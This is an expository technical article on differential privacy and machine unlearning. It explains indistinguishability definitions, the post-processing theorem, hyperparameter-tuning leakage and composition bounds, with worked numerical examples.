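# Post-processing and composition in differential privacy and in machine unlearning

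## What differential privacy and machine unlearning guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for releasing statistics or trained models computed from personal data. An algorithm meets it if every possible output would have been nearly as likely with any one person's record missing, so the output reveals very little about whether that record was included. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it to release redistricting data from the 2020 census. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published official guidance on how to judge claims about DP, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

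Machine unlearning handles requests to delete a person's record after a model has been trained on it, a right that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation grants. Deleting the record from a database is easy, but the model's parameters still depend on it. Retraining without the record removes that dependence, but for a large model this can take weeks and cost millions. An unlearning algorithm instead updates the existing model, aiming for the result that retraining would have given. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, wanted exactly that result. Later authors accepted a close approximation and took their measure of closeness from DP.

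DP owes much of its practical use to two properties, post-processing and composition. Post-processing is any further computation on an output that uses nothing else that depends on the protected data, and it cannot weaken a DP guarantee. Composition determines the guarantee that holds for several outputs taken together. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) argues that these properties are so central that, in most cases, a privacy measure without them is not a trustworthy indicator of privacy. Unlearning uses the same formula as DP, but whether it also has these properties depends on what the formula compares in each case.

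### Differential privacy and the guessing observer

Two datasets are neighbouring if they are identical except that one contains an extra record. A record can be defined in different ways, often as all of one user's data and sometimes as one user's data for one day. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) calls whatever is chosen as a record the privacy unit. Some authors define neighbouring datasets by changing a record's value instead of removing the record, which alters little besides constants.

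The measure of closeness applies to any two random outputs X and Y. In the form that Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, use, X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event B,

Pr[X ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ B] + δ and Pr[Y ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ B] + δ.

An event is any set of possible outputs, such as "the published average exceeds 0.5". A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if M(D) and M(D′) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure DP.

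An old survey technique shows ε at work. A respondent facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she tosses again and lets the second coin pick the answer. Someone whose true answer is yes then says yes three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says yes one time in four. The ratio is 3, so, as Cyffers notes, ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. (The neighbouring datasets here are the two possible values of one record.)

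For an observer who wants to know whether a particular record was in the data, ε limits how far the output can move his opinion. Kazan and colleagues make him as well informed as possible: he knows every other record, he knows the target's attributes, and he lacks only the fact of membership, to which he gives a prior probability p. By Bayes' rule the output multiplies his odds by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the record. Under pure DP this ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε, so his final probability lies between

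p / (p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's record is in the dataset, ε = 0.1 keeps his estimate between roughly 48% and 52% after he sees the output. At ε = 1 the range is 27–73%, which is no longer much protection.

In (ε, δ)-DP, δ limits how much probability any one event can gain beyond the factor e^ε. Kazan and colleagues warn against reading (ε, δ)-DP as pure DP that holds with probability 1 − δ. In their example of a staff survey with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−7, a manager initially assigns a 50% probability to one employee having given a particular answer. They can prove that the manager's estimate ends between 48% and 52% with probability at least 99%, a much weaker guarantee than 1 − 10^−7.

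A test makes ε and δ easier to read together. Suppose the observer must declare "used" or "not used". Let a be his false-alarm rate, the chance that he declares "used" when the record was absent, and b his rate of missed detections. The event "he declares used" has probability 1 − b with the record and a without it, so the definition gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε · a + δ. The opposite declaration gives 1 − a ≤ e^ε · b + δ. In other words:

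e^ε · a + b ≥ 1 − δ and a + e^ε · b ≥ 1 − δ.

A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP exactly when these bounds hold for every possible test and every neighbouring pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) relies on this theorem. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an observer who tolerates 5% false alarms detects at most about 5.5% of the records that were present. With ε = 0, the observer's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 1 − δ, compared with 1 for blind guessing.

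### Two definitions of unlearning

Let S be the training dataset, U the records to delete, and S∖U the retained data. The learner A trains on S to produce the original model A(S). The unlearner Ā takes A(S) and a request to delete U, and returns an updated model. This model is compared with the retraining reference, which is the model that training on S∖U would have produced or, since training usually involves randomness, the distribution of such models.

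Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, call the pair (A, Ā) (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset S of size n and every request U of at most m records, the outputs

Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) and Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U))

are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. T(S) stands for statistics that the learner stored for later use, such as a mean or a matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The unlearner receives these statistics, the model and the records to delete, but it does not receive S itself. The restriction is softer than it looks. As Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, remark, T(S) could formally be the whole dataset, so it has force only if one also insists that T(S) stay small.

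In this definition, the reference also passes through the unlearner Ā, with an empty request ∅. Sekhari and colleagues chose this so that the learner can be noise-free, with noise added only when somebody requests a deletion. An earlier definition by Antonio Ginart and co-authors compares the unlearned model with the learner's own output, which forces the learner to add noise even if nobody ever requests a deletion. For a lazy unlearner, meaning one that returns the model unchanged when asked to delete nothing, the reference is simply A(S∖U).

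An unlearner that ignores its input and always returns the same fixed model satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0, because both sides of the comparison end in that model. The definition therefore needs a separate condition to ensure that the model is useful. Sekhari and colleagues count how many records the unlearner can delete before the model's error on new data exceeds the best achievable error by more than a set amount.

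Certified removal, the definition in Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, closes that loophole. For a training set D and a record x, the removal mechanism M must make

M(A(D), D, x) and A(D∖x)

The definition requires the unlearning mechanism's output to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the learner's own output, so a mechanism that always returns a fixed answer fails unless the learner itself gives nearly the same answer. The mechanism also receives all of D, including the retained records. Anyone who uses that access must keep storing the data, and Huang and Canonne object to the definition for this reason, because a stored training set can be stolen.

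Both definitions compare distributions of models. Requiring only that the updated parameters lie near the retrained ones would not be enough, as Guo and colleagues show with a linear regression in which record i has a 1 in position i of its input, zeros elsewhere, and the target value i. Training that starts from zero weights puts a non-zero weight in position i only if record i was in the data. An update that shrinks this weight almost to zero brings the parameters very close to the retrained ones, but the remaining weight still reveals that record i was in the data. Closeness protects the record only when random noise is large enough to mask that weight.

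*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) uses a one-sided version of the guarantee, keeping only the inequality that stops an event from being much more likely under unlearning than under full retraining. They reason that evidence about whether the company fully retrained is a problem for it only when it suggests that the company did not. Their update algorithm may use the dataset as well as a stored state.

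### A mean of 1,000 values

Take 1,000 people, each with a value between 0 and 1. The learner publishes w, the mean of the values plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. A person with value x asks for deletion, and the unlearner returns

w′ = (1000w − x) / 999.

Sekhari and colleagues use the noise-free version of this rule as a simple example, and there it is exact: ε = δ = 0. To see what noise changes, let s be the sum of all the values and z the draw of noise, so that w = s/1000 + z. Then

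w′ = (s − x)/999 + (1000/999)z.

The first term is the mean of the 999 retained values, which is what retraining would compute. The second is the old noise, scaled up so that its standard deviation is 0.01001, which is 0.1% more than retraining would have given (0.01). A company that had kept the noise-free mean as hidden state, unpublished between deletions, could draw fresh noise and match retraining exactly. The rule needs w, x and the number 1,000, so the count is the only statistic to store. The unlearner is lazy, so Sekhari and colleagues' definition and certified removal have the same reference here.

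The two output distributions are bell curves with the same centre and very slightly different widths. At ε = 0, the smallest valid δ is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two curves. The difference is largest for the event that the output falls within about one standard deviation, 0.01, of the retained mean, which has probability 68.27% after retraining and 68.22% after unlearning. This difference is 0.00048, so the pair meets the definition for this deletion with ε = 0 and δ of about 0.0005. An observer who knows all 999 retained values and starts from even odds can correctly identify which procedure produced the output at most 50.02% of the time.

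These curves also illustrate the warning about δ. They cross at two points and differ everywhere else, so the pure bound with ε = 0 fails with probability 1. But δ is only 0.0005 because the differences are small.

If the unlearner had done nothing and returned w, the centre would have been off by up to 0.001, a tenth of the noise. At ε = 0, that error requires a δ of about 0.04, some eighty times larger. This δ is also the learner's DP guarantee at ε = 0 for datasets of this size.

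### One algorithm, or two pipelines

DP is a condition on a single algorithm that must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Because an observer could be curious about any record, the algorithm has to mask all of them, and the protection starts with the first publication.

Machine unlearning compares a pipeline that trains on the full dataset and then deletes a record with one that never trains on that record. The unlearning algorithm is given the record to delete, which makes its task much easier. The condition applies only to the final model w′. It doesn't limit what the original model w reveals or what someone could infer by comparing w with w′, and it guarantees nothing to people whose records stay in the dataset.

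An algorithm can therefore unlearn exactly without being differentially private. Guo and colleagues give the example of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by looking up the most similar training records. It stores the training records verbatim and is not differentially private. Deleting a record from storage gives the same result as retraining without that record.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A curator publishes the exact sum of everyone's values, Alice asks for hers to be deleted, and the curator publishes the sum of the rest. This is perfect retraining, with ε = δ = 0 under either definition above. Yet anyone who saw both sums can subtract the second from the first to get Alice's value. Her request exposed it to people who could not have deduced it from the first sum.

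Kaplan and colleagues attribute the problem to the definition, because matching retraining determines what the outputs are, whereas privacy concerns what they reveal. They propose requiring DP of the whole sequence of outputs, separately from the condition that the outputs track the surviving data. Their diagnosis seems right, because (ε, δ)-indistinguishability only compares two distributions, and the protection it gives depends on which two are compared.

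### Removing records and removing knowledge

Developers also speak of "unlearning" when they try to remove knowledge useful for building weapons, an artist's style or a planted backdoor from a model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the word for this and calling the removal of particular records' influence "untraining". Under that proposal, the definitions of Sekhari and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues describe untraining, though nearly everyone who works on them says unlearning.

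Removing the influence of records and removing a behaviour are judged against different reference models. For the first, the reference is a model trained on everything except those records. For the second, it is a model trained without any record that exhibits the behaviour, including records that nobody has listed. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a shape classifier and a request to delete two circles and a star. A model retrained without the three still recognises the deleted circles, since plenty of other circles remain, but it misclassifies the star because the data held few others. Retraining has completely removed the influence of the three records, but not the ability to recognise circles.

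Methods built for one aim do badly at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Shashwat Goel and co-authors on corrupted training data, in which methods designed to remove given records failed catastrophically when the request listed only some of the corrupted records. The mismatch can be greater with large language models, because developers often work from a pretrained model whose training data they do not control, and the examples they want it to forget may never have been in that data. If a record was never in the data, the retraining reference is the same as the original model, so an unlearner that does nothing satisfies the definition.

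An (ε, δ)-guarantee of either kind therefore limits the trace that particular records leave, but not what can be learned about people in general. In the standard example for DP, which Kazan and colleagues mention, a study finding that smoking causes lung cancer changes what an observer believes about a smoker's health, whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, the new mean w′ still describes the 999 people who remain after one person withdrew x, and if they resemble her, it is still a fair estimate of her value.

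## Post-processing under differential privacy

Once a company publishes a differentially private statistic or model, it cannot control what recipients do with it. They may round the numbers, compress the model, train another model on its predictions, or attack it with methods not yet invented. The post-processing theorem covers all these uses. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and g is any map, deterministic or random, that works only from M's output, then g(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

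ε and δ stay the same however elaborate g is and however much computing power it needs. The publisher therefore doesn't have to foresee any particular use or attack. A guarantee for a model's parameters also holds for everything the model later predicts, and recipients can clean up noisy outputs without asking whether they are doing harm.

### Proof

Take a deterministic g first, such as rounding to the nearest whole number. Let B be an event about the processed output, and let g⁻¹(B), its preimage, be the set of original outputs that g sends into B. If B is "the published count is 12", the preimage is the range of noisy counts from 11.5 to 12.5. The processed output falls in B exactly when the original output falls in g⁻¹(B), so

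Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ B] = Pr[M(D) ∈ g⁻¹(B)]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ g⁻¹(B)] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ B] + δ.

The middle step applies the DP inequality for M, which holds for every event, including this one. Swapping D and D′ gives the inequality in the other direction.

If g is random, let r be its sequence of coin tosses and g_r the map that r produces. Each g_r is deterministic, so it satisfies the inequality above, and averaging both sides over r preserves the inequality. The tosses are independent of M's noise and have the same distribution whichever dataset M ran on, so the two probabilities average to Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ B] and Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ B]. The constant δ is unchanged.

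Le Ny and Pappas (2012), in *Differentially Private Filtering*, knew of no earlier proof for random maps with δ > 0. In their proof, which runs in a different order, they write k(y, B) for the probability that the map sends an output y into B, then extend the DP inequality from probabilities of events to averages of functions such as k.

Both arguments hold for any two (ε, δ)-indistinguishable distributions and don't require D and D′ to be neighbours. This makes an unlearning version of the theorem possible.

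### A test after the map is a test before it

The theorem is almost obvious if we consider the observer who must declare "used" or "not used". If he has a rule for deciding from the processed output alone, anyone with the original output could apply g, follow the same rule, and get the same rates of false alarms and misses. Processing therefore makes no new tests possible, and it may rule some out.

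Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state the post-processing property for a whole curve of error rates. Their trade-off function gives the lowest miss rate that any test can reach at each false-alarm rate, and processing cannot lower this curve anywhere. They also use a converse by David Blackwell. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate, then some random map turns the easier pair into the harder one. The curve therefore contains everything that matters for telling a pair apart, unlike a single choice of ε and δ.

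Under the data processing inequality, a similar result in information theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. For DP, the corresponding quantity is the largest value of P(B) − e^ε · Q(B) over all events B, where P and Q are the two output distributions. It equals the smallest δ that satisfies the DP bound on P in terms of Q at that ε. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms*, note that applying the same map to P and Q cannot increase this quantity.

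*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) makes post-processing an axiom that any definition of DP must satisfy. This rules out some definitions that look reasonable. One of them, probabilistic DP, requires the ratio of the two probabilities to stay between e^−ε and e^ε except on outputs with total probability at most δ. It is the reading of (ε, δ)-DP that Kazan and colleagues warn against. Take ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and three possible outputs:

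| Output | Probability with the record | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.001 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 · e^−0.1 ≈ 0.452 |
| c | 0.499 | ≈ 0.548 |

Only output a violates the bound on the ratio, and it has probability 0.001, so the requirement holds. If the publisher merges a and b into one output, its probabilities are 0.501 and 0.452. Their ratio is slightly above e^0.1, so the bound now fails with probability 0.501. The merger does not affect the (ε, δ)-DP guarantee, because the excess 0.501 − e^0.1 · 0.452 is still 0.001.

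A recipient who already has output a, b or c learns nothing more by merging them, so the problem arises only when the publisher merges them and releases only the result. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) calls these two cases receiver and sender post-processing, and shows that its own family of privacy guarantees always holds under receiver post-processing but not always under sender post-processing. DP holds under both, so its guarantee still applies when software transforms a private output several times before anyone outside sees it.

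### What the map may use

The post-processing guarantee requires the map to work from the output of M alone. Le Ny and Pappas state the exact condition that, given an output of M, the distribution of the final result must not depend any further on the dataset. Gupta and colleagues use the term "data-independent post-processing".

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some diagnosis after adding Laplace noise with scale 2. The probability of this noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the published count satisfies pure DP with ε = 0.5. The hospital may also round the noisy count and replace negative values with zero without weakening this guarantee, since neither step uses the true count.

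But suppose the data holder also wants to avoid embarrassing errors, so it moves any noisy count more than 5 away from the true count to exactly 5 away. Let the true count be 101 with a certain patient and 100 without him. A published value of 106 then appears in about 4% of releases if he is in the data and never if he is not. An observer who knows everyone else's data and sees 106 can be certain that he is in the data. The correction makes the count more accurate, but the release can't satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ below about 0.04, however large ε is.

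The second breach is harder to spot because it involves nothing that looks like private data. The company in the earlier example publishes w, the mean of 1,000 values plus Gaussian noise z. It can safely publish the standard deviation of z, but if it also publishes the value of z, perhaps to be open about the error, anyone can compute w − z and get the exact mean. Although z alone is independent of the data, for a given w it equals w minus the true mean, so it depends on every record. The proof's step of averaging over the coins r then fails, because it requires r to be independent of M's noise. Software can break this condition by accident if a later step restarts the random-number generator from the same seed.

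An observer may already know the other 999 values and can use them in any calculation. His knowledge is the same whether or not the target's record was included, so for that pair of datasets his calculation is ordinary post-processing. A publisher cannot use the values this freely, because its calculation must protect all 1,000 people at once.

### Choosing among private outputs

A map that reveals nothing about the data by itself can still leak information if someone used the data to choose it. For example, suppose a company has two public models, neither trained on its data, so publishing either one has ε = 0. The company releases whichever model labels more of its own records correctly, and the first model wins ties. Each model labels 500 of the 1,000 records correctly, so the company releases the first. If the data included one more record, which only the second model labels correctly,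 the company would release the second. Anyone who knows the other 1,000 records can therefore tell from the released model whether that record was in the data.

In practice this happens when developers tune hyperparameters, the settings of a training algorithm such as its learning rate, by training many times and keeping the best model. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) construct an example in which they train a simple classifier on 40 points and then again with eight outliers added. Accuracy was highest with the outliers when the weight on misclassified points was around 8, but raising that weight only made the model worse when the outliers were absent. The chosen weight alone could therefore show whether the outliers were in the data. Tuning without privacy and then training one final time with DP, which they describe as common practice,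 does not prevent this.

Training every candidate with DP helps, but the overall guarantee is weaker than that of a single run. If the scores are private too, picking the best model is post-processing of all m runs. The post-processing theorem then preserves the guarantee for the m runs together, which is mε by the simplest composition rule. Papernot and Steinke prove that the full mε can be necessary even when only the best model is published.

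Suppose each run scores either "high" or "low", and the probability of "low" is 0.5 if a record is present and 0.5 · e^−0.1 if it is absent. Each run has ε = 0.1. The best of ten independent runs is low only if all ten are low, so the ratio of the probabilities of that outcome with and without the record is (e^0.1)^10 = e, or about 2.7. Selecting the best of the ten runs therefore has ε = 1.

The remedy is to make the number of runs random. If it follows a geometric distribution with mean ten, the ratio in this example is only about 1.19, because an all-low result now most likely comes from a search that stopped after one run. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that a geometric number of runs keeps the total privacy loss to at most 3ε, and Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a different distribution. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and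 Upadhyay, 2026) reports a lower-bound argument by Liu and Talwar which indicates that about 2ε is the best achievable under a reasonable notion of accuracy.

Choosing hyperparameters uses none of the privacy budget, the total privacy loss that the publisher is willing to accept, only if the choice does not depend on the private data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) assigns zero privacy loss to default hyperparameters, provided that good defaults exist. Scoring models on the training records uses more of the budget, whereas Papernot and Steinke point out that scoring them on held-out records does not require splitting it. The held-out records still need their own protection, so *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) adds noise to the validation loss and reserves half of its total budget for choosing the learning rate.

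Other researchers leave hyperparameter search out of their privacy accounting. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) states that its guarantees exclude the hyperparameter sweep, on the grounds that the sweep would add the same privacy loss to every method and that noise in the selection would blur the comparison. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but if someone released one of the winning models, the stated ε would not be a valid guarantee for the people in the data.

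### Adding noise afterwards

The theorem only says that processing cannot weaken a guarantee. A random map can also strengthen it, an effect known as amplification.

The noisy mean w shows by how much. Dong and colleagues summarise such a release by a single number, μ, the largest shift that one person's value can cause divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For w, μ = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a standard normal distribution from one shifted by 0.1. They call this guarantee Gaussian DP, and it converts exactly into a δ for every ε:

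δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

Suppose a partner firm receives w, adds its own independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, and publishes only the result. The variances add, as in an example from Balle and colleagues, so the total noise has standard deviation √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.0141 and μ falls to 0.071. The smallest valid δ drops from 0.040 to 0.028 at ε = 0, and from 0.0088 to 0.0026 at ε = 0.1. The tradeoff is that the published mean is about 41% noisier. The privacy guarantee against the partner itself does not improve, because the partner still holds w.

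Balle and colleagues relate amplification to how weakly the map's output depends on its input. In the simplest case, the map's output distributions for any two inputs differ by at most γ on every event, and δ shrinks to at most γδ. A partner that discarded w 30% of the time and published a random number instead would have γ = 0.7. This rule doesn't help with Gaussian noise, because inputs that are far enough apart give output distributions that hardly overlap, so γ is practically 1. For such maps, Balle and colleagues use a finer argument that accounts for the distance between inputs. Some unlearning algorithms use the same effect by fine-tuning a model with noise after a deletion.

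More noise does not improve every kind of guarantee. If the hospital added a second draw of Laplace noise with scale 2 to its count, the pure DP guarantee would still be ε = 0.5. Pure DP depends on the worst ratio over all outputs, and far in the tails one extra patient still changes the probability by a factor of almost e^0.5. Balle and colleagues prove this, and find that the second draw improves the guarantee under Rényi DP, a variant that averages over outputs instead of taking the worst.

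*Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) gives an efficient random map that uses noise to turn an (ε, δ)-DP output into one satisfying pure DP (δ = 0) with a somewhat larger parameter, ε + ε′. This is consistent with the post-processing theorem because the new output still satisfies the original (ε, δ) guarantee.

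## Composition under differential privacy

Most people's records contribute to many data releases, which an observer can compare. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its employees' health care and regularly receives the number of them in cancer treatment. If the number rises on the day a new employee joins, the employer can guess that she is in treatment, even though each count covers all employees. Adding independent noise to each count hides the change, because the difference between two noisy counts is also noisy. This protection weakens as the number of releases grows, and composition theorems quantify by how much.

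### Adding up ε

Suppose k mechanisms M₁, …, M_k run on the same dataset with independent noise, and each M_j satisfies pure DP with parameter ε_j. Because the noise is independent, the probability of seeing the outputs y₁, …, y_k together is the product of their separate probabilities. For neighbouring datasets D and D′, the ratio of the two joint probabilities is therefore

(Pr[M₁(D) = y₁] / Pr[M₁(D′) = y₁]) × … × (Pr[M_k(D) = y_k] / Pr[M_k(D′) = y_k])

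≤ e^ε₁ × … × e^ε_k = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k).

Summing over the lists of outputs in an event gives the same bound for the event. (For continuous outputs, densities replace probabilities.) Together, the k outputs satisfy pure DP with parameter ε₁ + … + ε_k, or kε if every mechanism has the same ε. This rule is called basic composition.

In practice, an analyst often looks at one answer before deciding what to ask next. The outputs are then no longer independent, but their joint probability is still a product. For three mechanisms it is

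Pr[M₁(D) = y₁] × Pr[M₂(D, y₁) = y₂] × Pr[M₃(D, y₁, y₂) = y₃].

Smith (2025) points out in *Lecture 10* that each factor for D and the matching factor for D′ are conditioned on the same earlier outputs. The two factors therefore compare the same algorithm on two datasets, regardless of how the analyst chose it. Their ratio is still at most e^ε_j, so the sum of the parameters remains a valid bound.

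*Boosting and Differential Privacy*, by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, allows even more freedom by letting an adversary pick a mechanism and two neighbouring datasets in each round of an experiment. One dataset might contain Bob's data and the other junk in its place. The adversary sees either the output for Bob's data in every round or the output for the junk in every round, and tries to work out which. Since the datasets can change between rounds, the theorem covers all the releases that use Bob's data during his life, even if they come from organisations that are unaware of each other.

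When δ > 0, the δs add up as well, so k mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-DP are together (kε, kδ)-DP. Steinke proves such results by splitting each output distribution into two parts. With probability 1 − δ the output comes from a part that satisfies the pure bound, and with probability δ it comes from a part that may reveal anything. All k outputs come from the well-behaved parts with probability at least 1 − kδ, and the argument for pure DP applies to those. (An output need not show which part it came from.)

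For pure DP, kε is the best possible bound in general. Suppose a publisher releases ten counts, each with Laplace noise of scale 10, so that each has ε = 0.1, and one person adds 1 to every count. If all ten noise draws are positive, each published value is e^0.1 times as likely with her record as without it, and the ten together are e times as likely, which is the most that ε = 10 × 0.1 = 1 allows. But the probability of ten positive draws is only 1 in 2^10 = 1,024, and Steinke observes that such extreme outputs are rare in general. Allowing a small δ makes it possible to ignore them.

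### Privacy loss as a random variable

Let P and Q be the output distributions with and without the record. The privacy loss measures how strongly an output y points to one of them:

Z = ln(P(y) / Q(y)), where y comes from P.

A positive loss is evidence that the record was in the data, and a negative loss is, in this case, misleading evidence that it was not. Under pure DP, the loss Z lies between −ε and ε. When several mechanisms run with independent noise, their probability ratios multiply, so their losses add.

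A version of the coin-toss survey with ε = 0.1 gives the true answer with probability 52.5% and the opposite answer with probability 47.5%. The loss is 0.1 when the answer is true and −0.1 when it is not, so the average loss is 0.005, or about ε²/2. If the same person answers the same question 100 times, most of the losses cancel. Their total has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches 10, the limit under basic composition, only if all 100 answers are true, which has probability of about 10^−28.

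### The advanced bound

Dwork and colleagues used this cancellation to derive a bound that holds for any k mechanisms with the same ε, even if an analyst chooses them adaptively.

The average loss of one mechanism is the sum of P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outputs y. The average of ln(Q(y)/P(y)) under Q is never negative, so adding it can only increase the result. The two averages together equal the sum of

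(P(y) − Q(y)) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The logarithm is at most ε in absolute value, and P(y) and Q(y) differ by at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller one. The smaller values add up to at most 1 over all y, so the average loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1). This bound holds whatever the earlier outputs were, so the average losses of k mechanisms add up to at most kε(e^ε − 1).

The total can still exceed its average, but Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded random steps strays. Here each step lies between −ε and ε, and the probability that the total exceeds its average by more than tε√k is at most e^(−t²/2). Setting this probability equal to δ′ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ′)). With probability at least 1 − δ′, the total loss is then no more than

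ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

This implies (ε′, δ′)-DP. For any event B, the outputs in B with loss at most ε′ have total probability at most e^ε′ · Q(B) under P, and the rest have total probability at most δ′, so P(B) ≤ e^ε′ · Q(B) + δ′.

For 100 mechanisms with ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^−5, the square-root term is 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) ≈ 4.80, and the other term is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 1.05. The total is ε′ ≈ 5.85, compared with 10 under basic composition. If each mechanism also had its own δ, the overall δ would be 100δ + 10^−5. Smith proves a version with a smaller bound on the average loss, ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which equals the average in the survey example. This bound lowers the total to 5.30.

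Basic composition is better for a small number of mechanisms. With ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^−5, it gives a lower total than the formula of Dwork and colleagues for up to 28 mechanisms. The advanced bound is better when k is large and ε is small, because the square-root term then dominates. A statistical agency publishing four times as many figures under the same overall guarantee needs about twice as much noise in each with the advanced bound, and four times as much with basic composition.

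### The optimal bound

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact limit for composing k mechanisms that are all (ε, δ)-DP. Smith explains it with a "leaky" version of the survey. With probability δ, the leaky survey reveals outright whether the record is present, and otherwise it behaves like the ordinary survey with parameter ε. For any pair of neighbouring datasets, a random map can turn the leaky survey's answer into the output of any other (ε, δ)-DP mechanism. This follows from Blackwell's converse to the post-processing theorem.

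The outputs of k mechanisms are therefore post-processing of k independent answers to the leaky survey, even when an analyst chooses each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs. By the post-processing theorem, the outputs can't make two neighboring datasets easier to tell apart than the answers do. The leaky survey is itself (ε, δ)-DP, so no smaller bound holds for all (ε, δ)-DP mechanisms. The remaining step is to count how many of the k answers favor each dataset.

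For 100 mechanisms, each with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and an overall δ of 10^−5, the exact total ε is about 4.31. Part of the improvement on 5.30 comes from a more careful treatment of δ. In the worst case, the total loss exceeds 4.31 with probability about 5 × 10^−5, but usually by only a small amount. Only the amount by which P(B) exceeds e^4.31 · Q(B) counts towards δ, and that is at most 10^−5.

An ε of 4.31 is still a weak guarantee, since it allows an observer's odds to rise 74-fold. Even in the worst case, though, they usually rise less than fivefold, because the total privacy loss is typically between −0.5 and 1.5.

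*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) proves that the optimal bound for composing mechanisms with different parameters is the same whether the mechanisms are fixed in advance or chosen adaptively. Finding this bound exactly is computationally hard, and Dong and colleagues note that practitioners have to approximate it.

### Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise the exact rule is much simpler. The privacy loss of a release with parameter μ follows a normal distribution with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and both means and variances add. The total loss of several releases is therefore the same as that of a single release with

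μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²).

*Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) states this rule for any mechanisms that satisfy Gaussian DP, including those that don't add Gaussian noise.

One release of the company's noisy mean has μ = 0.1. If the company publishes the mean 25 times with fresh noise each time, μ rises to √(25 × 0.01) = 0.5. An observer who averages the 25 numbers reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.01/√25 = 0.002. One person can still shift the mean by 0.001, so the average alone also has μ = 0.001/0.002 = 0.5.

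The average contains everything the 25 releases reveal about the data. Anyone who has only the average can generate 25 random deviations that sum to zero, with the right spread, and add each one to the average. The resulting list has the same distribution as the real one. Post-processing can therefore turn the list into the average and the average into an equivalent list, so neither can be easier to test than the other.

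For an observer who accepts 5% false alarms, the maximum detection rate rises from 6.1% after one release to 12.6% after 25. At ε = 0, one release has δ ≈ 0.040. Basic composition adds up the δs, giving δ ≈ 0.997 for 25 releases, which is almost no guarantee. The true value is 0.197. Dong and colleagues attribute such overestimates to reducing the trade-off function to a single pair (ε, δ) before composing.

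### Whole curves and several constraints at once

In f-DP, a privacy guarantee is stated as a whole trade-off function f. Dong and colleagues show that f-DP has an exact composition rule and that, under suitable conditions, the composition of many mechanisms, each with a very small privacy loss, converges to Gaussian DP. In one of their examples, the Gaussian approximation is already very close for ten mechanisms.

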